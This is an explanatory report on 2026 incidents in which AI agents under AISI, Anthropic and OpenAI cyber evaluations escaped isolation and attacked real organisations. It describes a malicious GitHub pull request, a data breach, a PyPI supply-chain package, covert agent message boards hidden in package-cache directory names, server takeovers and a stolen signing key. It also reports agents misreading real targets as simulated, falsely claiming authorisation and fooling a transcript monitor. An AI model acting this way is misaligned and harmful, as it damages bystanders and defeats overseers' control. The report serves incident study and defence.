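A bystander's sandbox did contain the malicious code. Chaos Labs describes a GitHub user, probably Demir, who ran the code in a container. The agent briefly gained full control inside the container and looked for GitHub credentials but found none, and AISI saw no sign that it got any further. The container helped because the danger at that point was to the machine running the code. AISI's virtual machines protected AISI in the same way, but they could not protect a person who received a message from inside them.

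### Causes in the set-up and in the model

According to AISI, the agents did all of this to solve the challenge, and they kept looking for new routes when the first ones failed. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended scope. AISI suspects that nearly impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive solutions. But some agents acted the same way when they had the instructions they needed, so the faulty prompts cannot be the whole cause.

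AISI had also not told the agents to leave real people alone. The law firm Pinsent Masons, citing the technical report, notes that nobody had "explicitly told" the agents what they were prohibited from doing on the internet. AISI had not thought such instructions were clearly necessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as its developers intend. Replit's agent broke a written ban, so it is uncertain how much a ban would have helped here. On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic each published a set of experiments relevant to this question.

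Anthropic repeatedly restarted Mythos 5 from a point in the transcript before the attack and let it continue. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that the model launched the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with between 0% and 13% for three other models. Infobae reports that the rate fell from 83% to 13% when the researchers edited the model's own notes to include a warning that its actions could harm real people. But once an attack was under way, the model gave it up in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when the researchers inserted explicit evidence that the developers were real. Anthropic calls this "momentum," meaning that after several steps, the model's progress notes made the plan look as if someone had already checked it.

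AISI's researchers got a less encouraging result in simulated copies of the evaluation. They gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of its actions so far, edited to state that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that this did not make the model attack less often. The two teams started from different material and may have worded their warnings differently, and either difference could explain the disagreement. Even on Anthropic's figures, the model went ahead despite an early warning in roughly one replay in eight. A network rule blocking everything sent to GitHub would have stopped the pull request in all of them.

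The open connection made the attack possible but was not enough to cause it. Five of the seven models took no unsanctioned action in 44 runs on the same ranges. They may have lacked the skill rather than the inclination, so these runs are weaker evidence than Anthropic's replays, in which several models continued the same transcript and only one usually attacked. Both developers at first emphasised the testing environment. In statements in Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests*, OpenAI called for better standards for test environments, and Anthropic called for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely. By October, Anthropic also attributed the behaviour to wider problems with how its model acts in evaluations.

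### What the model took to be real

In August, AISI could not say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed it was in a fictional scenario. The technical report carefully describes the targets as "what were, in practice, real people and organisations", in a passage quoted by the software developer Willison (2026). The agent's written reasoning was inconsistent. At one point it wrote, "It seems more likely that we're actually in 2026 and GitHub is genuinely real" (quoted by iTnews), but it went on to treat the developers as part of the exercise. Infobae reports that it described the maintainers as simulated and other people in the same conversation as real.

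*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined this for AISI by putting the model back into simulated versions of the test. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other developers' models, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5. The Indian Express reports that the model never wrongly argued that a simulated target was real. A model that was merely confused would probably make errors in both directions.

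These findings make the model's stated belief weak evidence of what caused the attack, and the maintainer received the same pull request whatever the model believed. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that justifications like the model's could also make monitoring more difficult. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning may accept a calm explanation that everything is simulated. To judge whether the explanation is true, the monitor needs a list of the hosts that belong to the exercise, which the operator can supply without asking the model.

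### Monitoring, network rules and outside review

AISI's monitoring was not built to watch the evaluation, and it detected the agent's traffic after the fact because the use of Tor made that traffic unusual. If the agent had reached GitHub over an ordinary connection throughout, AISI might have noticed much later. AISI concedes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. The maintainer who refused the code was unpaid, and AISI had neither chosen nor warned them.

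AISI announced finer network controls for its cyber ranges and monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions during an evaluation. Staff must now justify internet access for each evaluation instead of granting it by default. AISI also added checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route, and began to audit past evaluations for similar behaviour. iTnews reported that AISI had scanned about 40,000 old transcripts by August. In September, AISI used a full simulation to test GPT-6 Astra for the same kind of attack. By October, according to Anthropic, open internet access was no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

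In its follow-up of 23 October, AISI (2026) required evaluation environments to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. The July set-up met this requirement only for AISI's own systems. Three US agencies had issued similar voluntary guidance a week earlier. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, operators should restrict agents to a strict allowlist, route necessary access through a monitored gateway, and have people and AI systems attack these controls before relying on them.

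AISI said in August that it intended to have METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, carry out an independent review, and that the two were still settling its scope. AISI's list of posts up to 26 October includes no such review. METR signed an agreement with Anthropic, initially for eight weeks, for a separate investigation of incidents in Anthropic's own cybersecurity evaluations.

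## Anthropic's test machines that were connected to the internet by mistake

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had been online during cyber tests without anyone at the company knowing, whereas AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose. Irregular, an Israeli security company that tests models for AI developers, had built the environments. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the false statement to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure. He said the isolation controls "were not set up as they were intended", according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*, but he has disclosed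 few technical details.

The models reached the internet in different ways. One test machine had a direct connection. In another test, the model found login details inside the exercise that got it online. In a third, the model passed its traffic through the machines it was supposed to attack, which had their own connection. An operator who checks only the agent's own machine can miss this third kind of route, so the operator has to test for internet access from every machine the agent might take over.

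### The review of 141,006 runs

Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests and began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment. Among 141,006 runs in which Anthropic thought a model could have reached the internet, it found six in which a model had entered the production systems of outside organisations. The six runs made up three incidents and affected three organisations.

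Six of 141,006 runs is about one in 23,500. This rate is low, but Anthropic repeats its tests so often that it should still expect some failures. The rate is also a poor guide to other tests, because four of the six runs came from a single scenario.

The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, reports the same of all three, although Anthropic was still trying to contact the third. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic's Claude breached 3 orgs, uploaded PyPI malware during tests* (2026) points out that some of the activity went unnoticed for about three months, since the earliest incident dated from April. Each affected run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so somebody watching live would have had time to step in. Charlie Eriksen, a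 security researcher quoted by Nolan, found the apparent lack of real-time monitoring concerning.

### Claude Opus 4.7 and a company with the same name

Claude Opus 4.7 had to break into a fictional company's chat application and find a user's name. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model took about 1,800 actions against the intended target without success. It then looked for anything else that belonged to the fictional company and found the website of a real company with almost the same name.

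The model got in with basic techniques. It took credentials, reached a database with several hundred rows of production data, and downloaded users' email addresses and chat histories. Anthropic added in a longer assessment in September that the model had also deleted a user account.

The model had clear evidence that the target was real, and it wrote that it had found a real website with real users. It eventually recognised this in all four runs, and in two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Recognising that the target was real never led it to stop. In the run described here, the model lost access when the company's server stopped responding. When researchers later paused the transcript and asked the model whether it had authorisation, it answered yes in 75% of cases, but it always conceded that it had no permission when they asked who had granted it.

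While inside, the model found accounts that earlier intruders had created, and Anthropic suspects those intruders were other AI agents. If so, separate runs left traces for one another in a third party's database, much as AISI's agents did on GitHub.

### Claude Mythos 5 and the PyPI package

Claude Mythos 5 had to break into another fictional company. It reached the real internet about 30 actions into a run of nearly 1,900. It had found instructions in the exercise's files for new employees to install a certain Python package, which did not exist on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. The model decided to publish a malicious package under that name and wait for the fictional company to install it. Attacking a target through software it installs is called a supply-chain attack.

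To publish on PyPI, the model needed an account, which required an email address. Most of the email providers it tried asked for a phone number. It looked for a free number, then tried to find payment credentials and cryptocurrency online to pay for one, but failed. It eventually found a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked, registered, and published the package.

The package ran on 15 outside systems before PyPI's automated security removed it, less than an hour after publication. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security vendors, which install new packages in sandboxes to check them for malicious code. Nobody had used the package's name before, so no existing project depended on it, which probably explains why only scanners installed it.

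One scanner's sandbox contained working credentials. The package sent them to a collection point the model had set up, and the model used them to enter the vendor's live database. In the AISI incident, the malicious code also ran in a bystander's container but found no GitHub credentials to steal. A sandbox for suspicious code gives much weaker protection if it holds credentials for other systems and can send data out.

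Deleting the test machine could not have recalled the 15 copies already downloaded. Each scanner had downloaded its own copy and run the code during installation. It would not have stopped new downloads either, because PyPI distributes packages from its own servers. PyPI's removal of the package only prevented further downloads. The stolen credentials would still work until the vendor revoked them.

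The attack went from the test machine to PyPI, from PyPI to the scanners, and from one scanner to the vendor's database. The scanners opened their own connections to PyPI, so a network rule around the test could have blocked the upload but could not have stopped anyone from installing the package once it was uploaded.

The model noticed signs that the registry was real. It wrote that PyPI's protection against automated registrations "smells like the REAL internet", and that uploading to the real registry would be an attack and "NOT okay". In its next step, it decided that the internet was probably simulated. Its reasons included security certificates it did not recognise and a system date in 2026, which it took as proof of a staged environment. When the scanners installed its package, it treated them as scripted actors in the exercise. It was still preparing another malicious package when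 the session timed out.

### An internal research model that stopped

The third incident involved an unreleased research model, roughly as capable as Mythos 5. It was attacking its assigned target through a gateway when the environment automatically shut the target down after 24 hours. The model then looked for the target elsewhere and reached the public internet.

Unlike Mythos 5, this model tested at length whether the internet it had reached was real. It found genuine security certificates, which suggested that it was, but also a missing public storage folder and replies that seemed too fast. It concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet. It scanned about 9,000 addresses and assumed the neighbouring machines were other competitors' targets. It used standard methods to break into one company's application, downloaded files, and installed a script for controlling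 the machine remotely.

Later the model recognised a real company's name, declared the system out of scope and stopped the attack. The company still had to clean up the intrusion, because stopping an attack does not remove a script or return downloaded files.

In July, Anthropic presented this as the behaviour it most wanted to see. Its researchers then restarted the model from the moment of recognition, and it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If the model had the same independent chance of stopping in every further ten actions, half of all runs would stop within about 120 actions. If each decision to stop or continue depends on the earlier ones, a run that continues once may continue indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

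### A fourth incident, missed by the first search

On 9 September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's. The model tried to end the task because it was now impossible, but a fault in Anthropic's harness stopped the command from working. The model tried to end the task seven more times.

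Between these attempts, the model kept looking for the target and found the same route to the internet that the research model later used. It entered a third party's machine, gained administrator access with a password it found there, changed settings and read one person's private information. It briefly considered that the machine might be unrelated to the exercise, but otherwise treated it as part of the test. It stopped only when it had used up its text allowance.

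The July search had missed this run because it did not include every set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Anthropic found the missing set in August while gathering transcripts for METR. Its mistake about which tests were online had therefore also limited its search for the damage. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and Claude found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

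### What a false belief about the boundary does

A sentence in a prompt cannot close a network connection. In these tests, the sentence also gave the models a reason to misread what they found. Suppose that, because of the prompt, a model starts out 99% sure that everything it sees is simulated, so the odds of a real internet are 1 to 99. It then sees a sign that is 20 times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. By Bayes' rule, it multiplies the odds by 20:

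(1 / 99) × 20 = 20 / 99

The probability that the internet is real is now about 17%, so a careful reasoner would still think a simulation more likely. A second independent, equally strong sign raises it to 80%, and a third to 99%. These numbers are only illustrative, and a realistic test range would produce weaker signs. But they suggest that the prompt can explain an early mistake more easily than one that lasts for hundreds of actions.

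Over the whole incident, Mythos 5 clearly identified only three of its commands' results, about 1%, as coming from real systems. When Anthropic later showed the results, one at a time, to fresh copies of the same model, they judged that 79% came from real systems. In July, Anthropic had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model. In September, it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards continuing, and that Anthropic should not have inferred what the models believed from what they wrote.

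To find out what would have stopped the models, the researchers edited the transcripts and let the models continue.

| Model | What the researchers added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs of a real server | No significant change in its actions |
| Mythos 5 | An explicit statement that the host was on the public internet | No uploads by the original route, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated one |
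| Mythos 5 | A reminder of the permitted targets, just before its next action | Stopped in 90% of replays |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder, three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company had existed for years | Acted against the company in 67%, compared with 69% without the record |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system forbidding access | Acted in 23%, almost always only reading data |
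| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | Never acted |
| Research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the situation was real | Always stopped |

The explicit warnings worked much better than the ambiguous signs. But the researchers could warn that a host was real only because they already knew the connection was open. Neither company knew this during the original tests, so neither could have given that warning. A list of permitted targets avoids this problem because it is correct whether or not the connection exists. Even in the best case, though, Mythos 5 ignored a reminder of the permitted targets in one replay in ten.

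An operator can test whether the environment is isolated by having a program on each machine in the exercise try to contact an outside server that the operator controls. If the server records a request, the environment is open, whatever is written in the contract or the prompt. A failed request proves less, because another address or another type of traffic might still get through.

### Other companies that used Irregular

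Bloomberg reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI also disclosed hacking incidents in tests that Irregular oversaw, and it attributes the models' internet access to Irregular's errors. In some cases, the models broke into outside websites and other systems. Bloomberg does not say which companies' models did this, so Google's and Meta's may not have. Its report also leaves unclear whether those two companies' models had received the same false assurance as Claude.

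The shared supplier matters more than how the models compare. When several developers rely on one company's environments, a single mistake can expose all their tests to the internet at once, and each developer may assume that the supplier's isolation works. Lahav said the configuration was at fault and the models had not subverted any safeguards. This is compatible with Anthropic's later findings about its models, because a model can reason badly about a connection that somebody else left open.

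### New checks and the independent review

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, acknowledges that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic paused external cyber tests of unreleased models, and briefly paused internal tests, while it added more layers. It has resumed both.

Partners that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now, by default, run cyber tests in a sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model itself. They must keep the keys for that connection outside the sandbox and verify the isolation before every evaluation. Anthropic also asks them to have the model try to escape the sandbox beforehand, under close supervision, and to confirm that the task can be solved. The last check is meant to address what happened in the incidents, when two models looked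 elsewhere after their targets became unreachable.

Prompts must list what is in and out of scope and state limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" still applies if the connection turns out to be open, but "You do not have internet access" becomes false.

Anthropic also built a classifier that checks each action before it runs. If a model tries to break out or unexpectedly gets online, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic's tests suggest that such monitors would have caught the incidents. A separate monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers showed it only the commands and results, it flagged about half of them. This is direct evidence of the danger that Järviniemi and colleagues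 described in the AISI case.

Newer models reduce the risk but do not eliminate it. In a simulated version of the task, Claude Opus 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 31% of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. Anthropic cautions that its automated tester tried to provoke such behaviour and that the models correctly believed they were in a simulation.

Most of what outsiders know about the incidents still comes from Anthropic, which has published the transcript of the PyPI run so that others can check its analysis. METR's separate investigation has wider access, including to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. METR has published two reports on Anthropic since that agreement, but they cover other subjects. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and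 Barnes, 2026) assessed a company document from August. It was written without the access promised for the investigation, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. The other report, of 5 November, covers Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* confirms that this report is separate from the hacking investigation.

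## OpenAI's shared package server: how isolated agents came to affect one another

Anthropic's models got online because somebody had left a connection open. OpenAI had cut the direct connection for many of its runs, but between May and July 2026 its agents reached the internet through a package server the company ran for them. Agents in separate sandboxes also used this server to exchange messages, files and credentials. After finding each other inside OpenAI's network, some of them broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets.

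Most public knowledge of these events comes from two reports of 26 August 2026. One is OpenAI's technical report on its own investigation. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), which concentrates on 7 to 13 July. The three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They did not check the claims in OpenAI's report, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text.

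### One server behind many sandboxes

OpenAI gave each training or evaluation run its own container, with a command line and other tools such as a browser and a package installer. It set the network rules separately. When an agent needed a software library, its container requested it from Artifactory, JFrog's package proxy, which OpenAI hosted itself and which cached each library. OpenAI chose this design to reduce direct outside connections and make installation more reliable. Some runs could also load web pages through WebCache, a separate service that applied central rules.

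Artifactory played the same role in OpenAI's network as the package proxy in the earlier example of transitive reach. Under Lampson's transitivity rule, OpenAI had to confine Artifactory too, unless it could trust the server to do nothing for the agents except deliver packages.

Many runs also logged in to Artifactory with the same credential. The server treated them as one user, so OpenAI could not use that login to give one run fewer permissions than another, or revoke one run's access without cutting off the rest. Separate credentials would have helped with both problems, but they might not have isolated the runs from one another. Wijk and colleagues understand that Artifactory was not explicitly designed to isolate its users' activity. Agents could see in the cache which packages other agents were fetching, and some concluded from this that they were not alone.

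### Messages in the package store

The earliest agent file that OpenAI has found on this server dates from 20 April. On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to Google Drive files it could not reach. It attacked Artifactory to get online. The attack failed, but the agent accidentally left a file behind.

Four days later, another agent was missing a file from a protein database. Because agents working on other tasks might hold a copy, it left a note on Artifactory that asked them to upload one. On 13 May, other agents that were probing the server found such notes and began adding their own. OpenAI calls the result a message board. The agents did not need to exploit a software flaw to do this, because the shared credential allowed them to write files as well as install packages.

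The notes are an example of Lampson's storage channels, and deleting the container a note was written from did not delete the note. AISI's agents left messages for one another on GitHub in much the same way, but OpenAI's agents used a server that belonged to the operator.

In July, after OpenAI had rebuilt the server, agents found a way to send messages without writing any files. They created empty directories in the cache and put the text in the directory names, which other agents could read by listing the cache. According to Wijk and colleagues, this required only the permissions needed to install packages. The messages began with "zz" so that they appeared first in the agents' usual tool, which listed entries in reverse alphabetical order.

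OpenAI's timeline dates the first such message to 16:01 UTC on 8 July, while Wijk and colleagues place it at about 23:00. The two times probably refer to different directories. The agent that started the board spent about seven hours making test directories before it concluded that its task was impossible and used a directory name to ask for help.

Other agents had already opened a smaller board that day by a different method. They used Artifactory to request discussion pages with made-up names from a software-hosting site. Each request looked like an attempt to read a page, but Artifactory recorded the name in its cache, where other agents could find it.

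The boards also gave agents a memory that outlasted their sandboxes. Containers sometimes crashed and restarted from an earlier state, which erased the agent's recent work but not its messages, so agents began backing up their notes on the board. The agent that started the main board passed its findings to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget, which then assigned work to hundreds of other agents.

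### The server's internet connection

Artifactory needed an internet connection to fetch packages, and agents found ways to make it fetch other things. Security engineers call this server-side request forgery, where an attacker who cannot reach an address gets a server to send the request instead. The attempt on 8 May failed, but by 26 May agents had succeeded, partly by using information from the message board.

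A rule that limits only the sandbox's own connections does not stop forged requests, because the sandbox contacts only the package server, which the rules allow. The server then contacts the outside address, and it needs outside access to work. To notice the forgery, an operator has to check what the server requests and on whose behalf. Forged requests can also go inwards. On 12 June, agents got Artifactory to send a request to its own internal interface and return the answer.

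WebCache, which OpenAI had provided for access to web content, had a similar weakness in that it also let agents change things on the web. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated training workload found Hugging Face tokens that users had accidentally exposed online. They used the tokens to send write requests through WebCache and set up a small relay on Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the later intrusion.

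### Control of the server and the outage of 4 July

On 26 June, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation took control of Artifactory. They used the shared credential and a privilege-escalation flaw, which gives a user more rights than they should have, to obtain an administrator's token. They then created two administrator accounts and installed plugins that ran their commands on the server. Until then they had used the server to store text and relay requests. As administrators, they could change how it worked for every run that depended on it.

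A security tool raised an alert the next day, when agents scanned OpenAI's research network for open ports. The responders traced the scan to the evaluation and saw that agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a route into the network. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop.

The agents continued, and late on 4 July their heavy, simultaneous use of the server made it unavailable. OpenAI does not report how many other runs this affected, but a run that needed a new package during the outage could not have obtained it from that server. Neither report suggests that the agents caused the outage deliberately, and they depended on the server themselves.

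| What agents used the server for | First recorded | What they needed | After the rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving messages for other runs | 12 May | The shared credential | Resumed on 8 July without that credential |
| Sending requests to outside addresses | 26 May | A request-forgery flaw | Resumed on 8 July |
| Running the server as administrators | 26 June | The shared credential and a privilege-escalation flaw | Resumed on 13 July through a different flaw |

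### Why the rebuild did not end the problem

On 5 July, responders investigating the outage found the agents' accounts and plugins. OpenAI took the server offline, kept its storage as evidence and revoked the agents' credentials. A new Artifactory server went online early on 6 July with an empty cache, so the rebuild erased the message board as a side effect. OpenAI also removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the parts of the server with the known flaw, and restricted the types of request agents could send. It reported the flaw to JFrog the same day.

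At first these measures seemed to work. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server failed on 6 July, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the new server went online, agents used it to load a public bug-tracking page, and by that evening they had a new message board.

The main reason is that OpenAI had repaired the server but kept the design. Many runs still shared one server, which was connected to the internet and contained flaws that neither OpenAI nor JFrog knew about. Blocking one flaw meant the agents had to find another, and these evaluations tested their ability to find flaws.

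Removing the shared credential probably helped less than OpenAI had hoped, because the new server accepted some requests without a login. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that an agent created the message directories with unauthenticated requests. New runs still had to install packages, and anonymous access would have let them do so. OpenAI does not say whether it allowed anonymous access for this reason. If it did, it gave up the ability to tell from the credential which large group of runs a request came from.

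The rebuild also left the model unchanged. Most of the agents on the July board ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier board and internet relay were in use. In its review of the training records, OpenAI found rare cases in which agents learned to communicate through improvised channels, and training then reinforced the behaviour. Training changes a model's weights, which are kept when a sandbox is rebuilt, so a habit that helped an agent in May could return in July on an empty server. A capable agent might also have invented the method independently, since it could list the cache and had a reason to ask for help.

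Finally, the people who handled the outage lacked information that others in the company had. An internal team had noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May, and the on-call staff had identified the board on 27 June. According to OpenAI, its incident response leaders still did not know on 5 July that the board existed or understand why communication between agents mattered. They treated the event as a break-in on one server and fixed that server.

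### Twelve hundred agents on one board

On 7 and 8 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can exploit a flaw in a program. To prove it succeeded, an agent must retrieve a secret text called a flag. Wijk and colleagues count about 1,200 agents that used the main message board by 13 July, at most about 6% of those started. OpenAI searched for transcripts of agents that used this board and found 1,074 from the internal research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

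The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A directory name can hold only a short text, so they cut each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces. The messages and files took up about 1.2 million of the roughly 20 million entries in that part of the cache. From an initial inspection, Wijk and colleagues judged that fewer than 5% of the remaining entries came from ordinary use of the package server. Most of the others were traces of agents trying to cheat on their tasks, for example by requesting web addresses through the server.

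The count of messages is more reliable than the researchers' account of what the agents were trying to do. The agents marked their messages with the same two letters, so a simple search finds them. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication through Artifactory in this period. To interpret the messages, the researchers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the events, because people could not read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days. They warn that the model made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

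The exchange made the evaluation's results hard to interpret. Within an hour of the first message, an agent posted that the flags could probably be worked out from public information, and another agent later confirmed this for its own task. From then on, any agent that read the board could have submitted a correct flag without exploiting anything. Many chose not to because they believed OpenAI would check how they had obtained it, although OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag.

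Some agents directly harmed other runs. When one agent's container crashed and restarted for unknown reasons, others wanted to reproduce the effect, hoping that a restart would bring up an easier version of their target. One agent urged another, which had little of its budget left, to try a method that might permanently crash its own container. The second agent agreed, announced the experiment and never reported back, and its transcript ends shortly afterwards. The two sandboxes had no network connection to each other, but the agent in one very probably caused the run in the other to end by leaving a request on a package server, which the second agent carried out.

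### Tasks that nobody had solved

Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Yet these unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The two figures allow a comparison of how likely each kind of task was to come up there. Let *n* be the number of tasks discussed. Of the 198 unsolved tasks, 0.93*n* came up, and of the 700 others, 0.07*n*. The ratio of the two rates is

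(0.93*n* / 198) ÷ (0.07*n* / 700) ≈ 47

An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to appear on the board as one that some model had solved. The agents discussed at most 213 different tasks, because 93% of a larger number would exceed 198.

The figures fit both reports' explanation that agents looked for other routes when they could not make progress on the intended one. The agents in May had also begun with missing files. AISI suspected the same of its own test. But the figures do not separate a task's difficulty from the time spent on it. An agent that fails keeps working, and OpenAI found that agents allowed more reasoning were also more likely to join the board.

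The tasks that OpenAI's models never solved are also not necessarily impossible. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's developers that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the flaw that the task specifies. That would be about 270 to 360 tasks, more than the 198 that OpenAI's models had failed. One possible reason for the gap is that OpenAI's version of the test accepted a correct flag however the agent had obtained it, so a model could pass a task even if the specified flaw could not be exploited.

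Removing the impossible tasks would probably have reduced traffic on the board, but it would not have been a dependable safeguard. OpenAI says it cannot easily ensure that every problem in a large training run can be solved as intended.

### The substituted container image

OpenAI's evaluation infrastructure could also use Artifactory to get the images it needed to start containers for the target programs. Artifactory stored copies of these images, as it did of software libraries. From 9 July, an agent tried to exploit this to make its own task easier. It used a cache-poisoning flaw, which let it store content of its choice under a trusted name. Artifactory fetched an image that agents had prepared on an outside account and stored it under the name of a genuine image for the test.

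If OpenAI's infrastructure had then created or restarted a container using the genuine image name, it could have pulled the agents' image and run it automatically. The agent was trying to make this happen to its own target, but other runs could use the same cached name.

OpenAI confirmed the substitution and found no evidence that any other workload had fetched or run the image. The independent investigation partly supports this. Up to 13 July, Wijk and colleagues saw agents place modified targets in the cache but did not see any of them used. They also thought the plan might have had no chance of working, because the targets might never have come from that cache, whereas OpenAI treats the danger as real.

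A new run starts clean only if its image is clean. Here the image could come from a server that agents were able to alter, so replacing a sandbox could have brought the agents' code into the new one.

### The key that another model found

On 13 July, agents took control of the rebuilt server. They ran their own code on Artifactory by exploiting a deserialisation flaw, in which a program turns stored data back into working objects without first checking that they are safe. They copied the server's signing key, the secret it uses to mark login tokens as genuine. Anyone with this key can create an administrator's token that the server will accept.

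Six days later, agents in a separate evaluation found this key material in a part of the cache that anyone could read without logging in. Earlier agents had left it there, together with the means to decrypt it and code for forging tokens. The later agents ran on a different internal model, which OpenAI had trained differently in the final stages. They made a new administrator token and then gained administrator rights over a cluster of machines in OpenAI's research network.

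Stopping the runs of 13 July could not have prevented this, because the material was in the server's cache, not in the runs' sandboxes. Deleting the administrator accounts would not have been enough either, since anyone with the key could make a new token at any time. OpenAI needed to replace the key, but it did not yet know that agents had taken it. The July rebuild had wiped the server, but that was seven days before the theft.

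The activity of 19 July finally led OpenAI to discover what its agents had been doing. A monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual use of Artifactory's roles, and staff began to stop the evaluation about five and a half hours later. The next day they disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created.

### OpenAI's changes to its research network

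On 20 July, OpenAI blocked its research containers from using Artifactory, and later removed the server from the research environment. It also required every run there to use a microVM, at first denied all outgoing connections, and sharply reduced access to WebCache.

The longer-term plan applies stricter rules to runs with high-risk or untrusted code. These runs must use virtual-machine sandboxes and may not have direct or indirect internet access. Separate network controls apply at the sandbox and at the cluster of machines beneath it. Further controls are meant to stop a compromised service from changing its own network boundary. Agents had made such a change on 19 July, when they opened new routes from the internet towards OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that these runs can still reach. In August, it described much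 of this as work in progress.

Two layers are much safer than one if they fail independently. For example, if each wrongly lets through one attempt in 100, only one in 10,000 gets past both. This does not hold for a service that both layers permit, because one flaw in that service gets an agent past both. For the route that agents took in July, hardening supporting services therefore matters more than the second network layer.

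High-risk runs may still use one such service, which gives cached access to the internet for specific purposes. OpenAI mentions live fetching only for other runs, so high-risk runs are probably limited to stored copies, which would close the relay. Agents could still leave messages if their requests leave traces that other runs can read, but OpenAI has not published whether requests leave such traces.

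OpenAI also now expects responders to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, responders had correctly identified the message board, but the evaluation continued. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have called its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That system was not running on these evaluations in July.

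### Whether a properly configured sandbox would have sufficed

One could object that these events show only that the sandbox was badly configured, and that a good one would have contained the agents. Companies that sell sandboxes have a commercial interest in this argument, but it may still be right, depending on how broadly "sandbox" is defined.

If "sandbox" means only the barrier around an agent's code, the sandbox failed on 9 July, when two agents independently gained full control of the virtual machine beneath their containers. When the second agent tried to reach the internet from there, OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the connection, and it got online by exploiting Artifactory instead. Other agents had already used the server to reach the internet the day before, and agents could use the message board without escaping their containers. A perfect barrier would have kept the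 two agents out of the virtual machine, but agents could still have used the message board and reached the internet through Artifactory.

Adding network rules to the definition helps only if they block the package server. Even the strictest allowlist must include the server's address if agents are to install packages from it, and the agents' requests went to that address. OpenAI eventually blocked the server, which also cut off the packages it had supplied.

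The objection is most convincing when it includes the server's configuration. Xakep's *Модели OpenAI атаковали Hugging Face через 0-day в Artifactory* (2026) reports, citing JFrog's release notes, that an attacker can combine several of the flaws into a critical attack if anonymous access is on. Artifactory has anonymous access off by default, and JFrog advises against using it in production. OpenAI's timeline records that on 9 July agents used anonymous requests to obtain access tokens that lasted a year, so this setting may have made the July events much easier. It cannot explain the earlier events, because the agents used a valid credential to write their notes in May and the same credential to become administrators in June.

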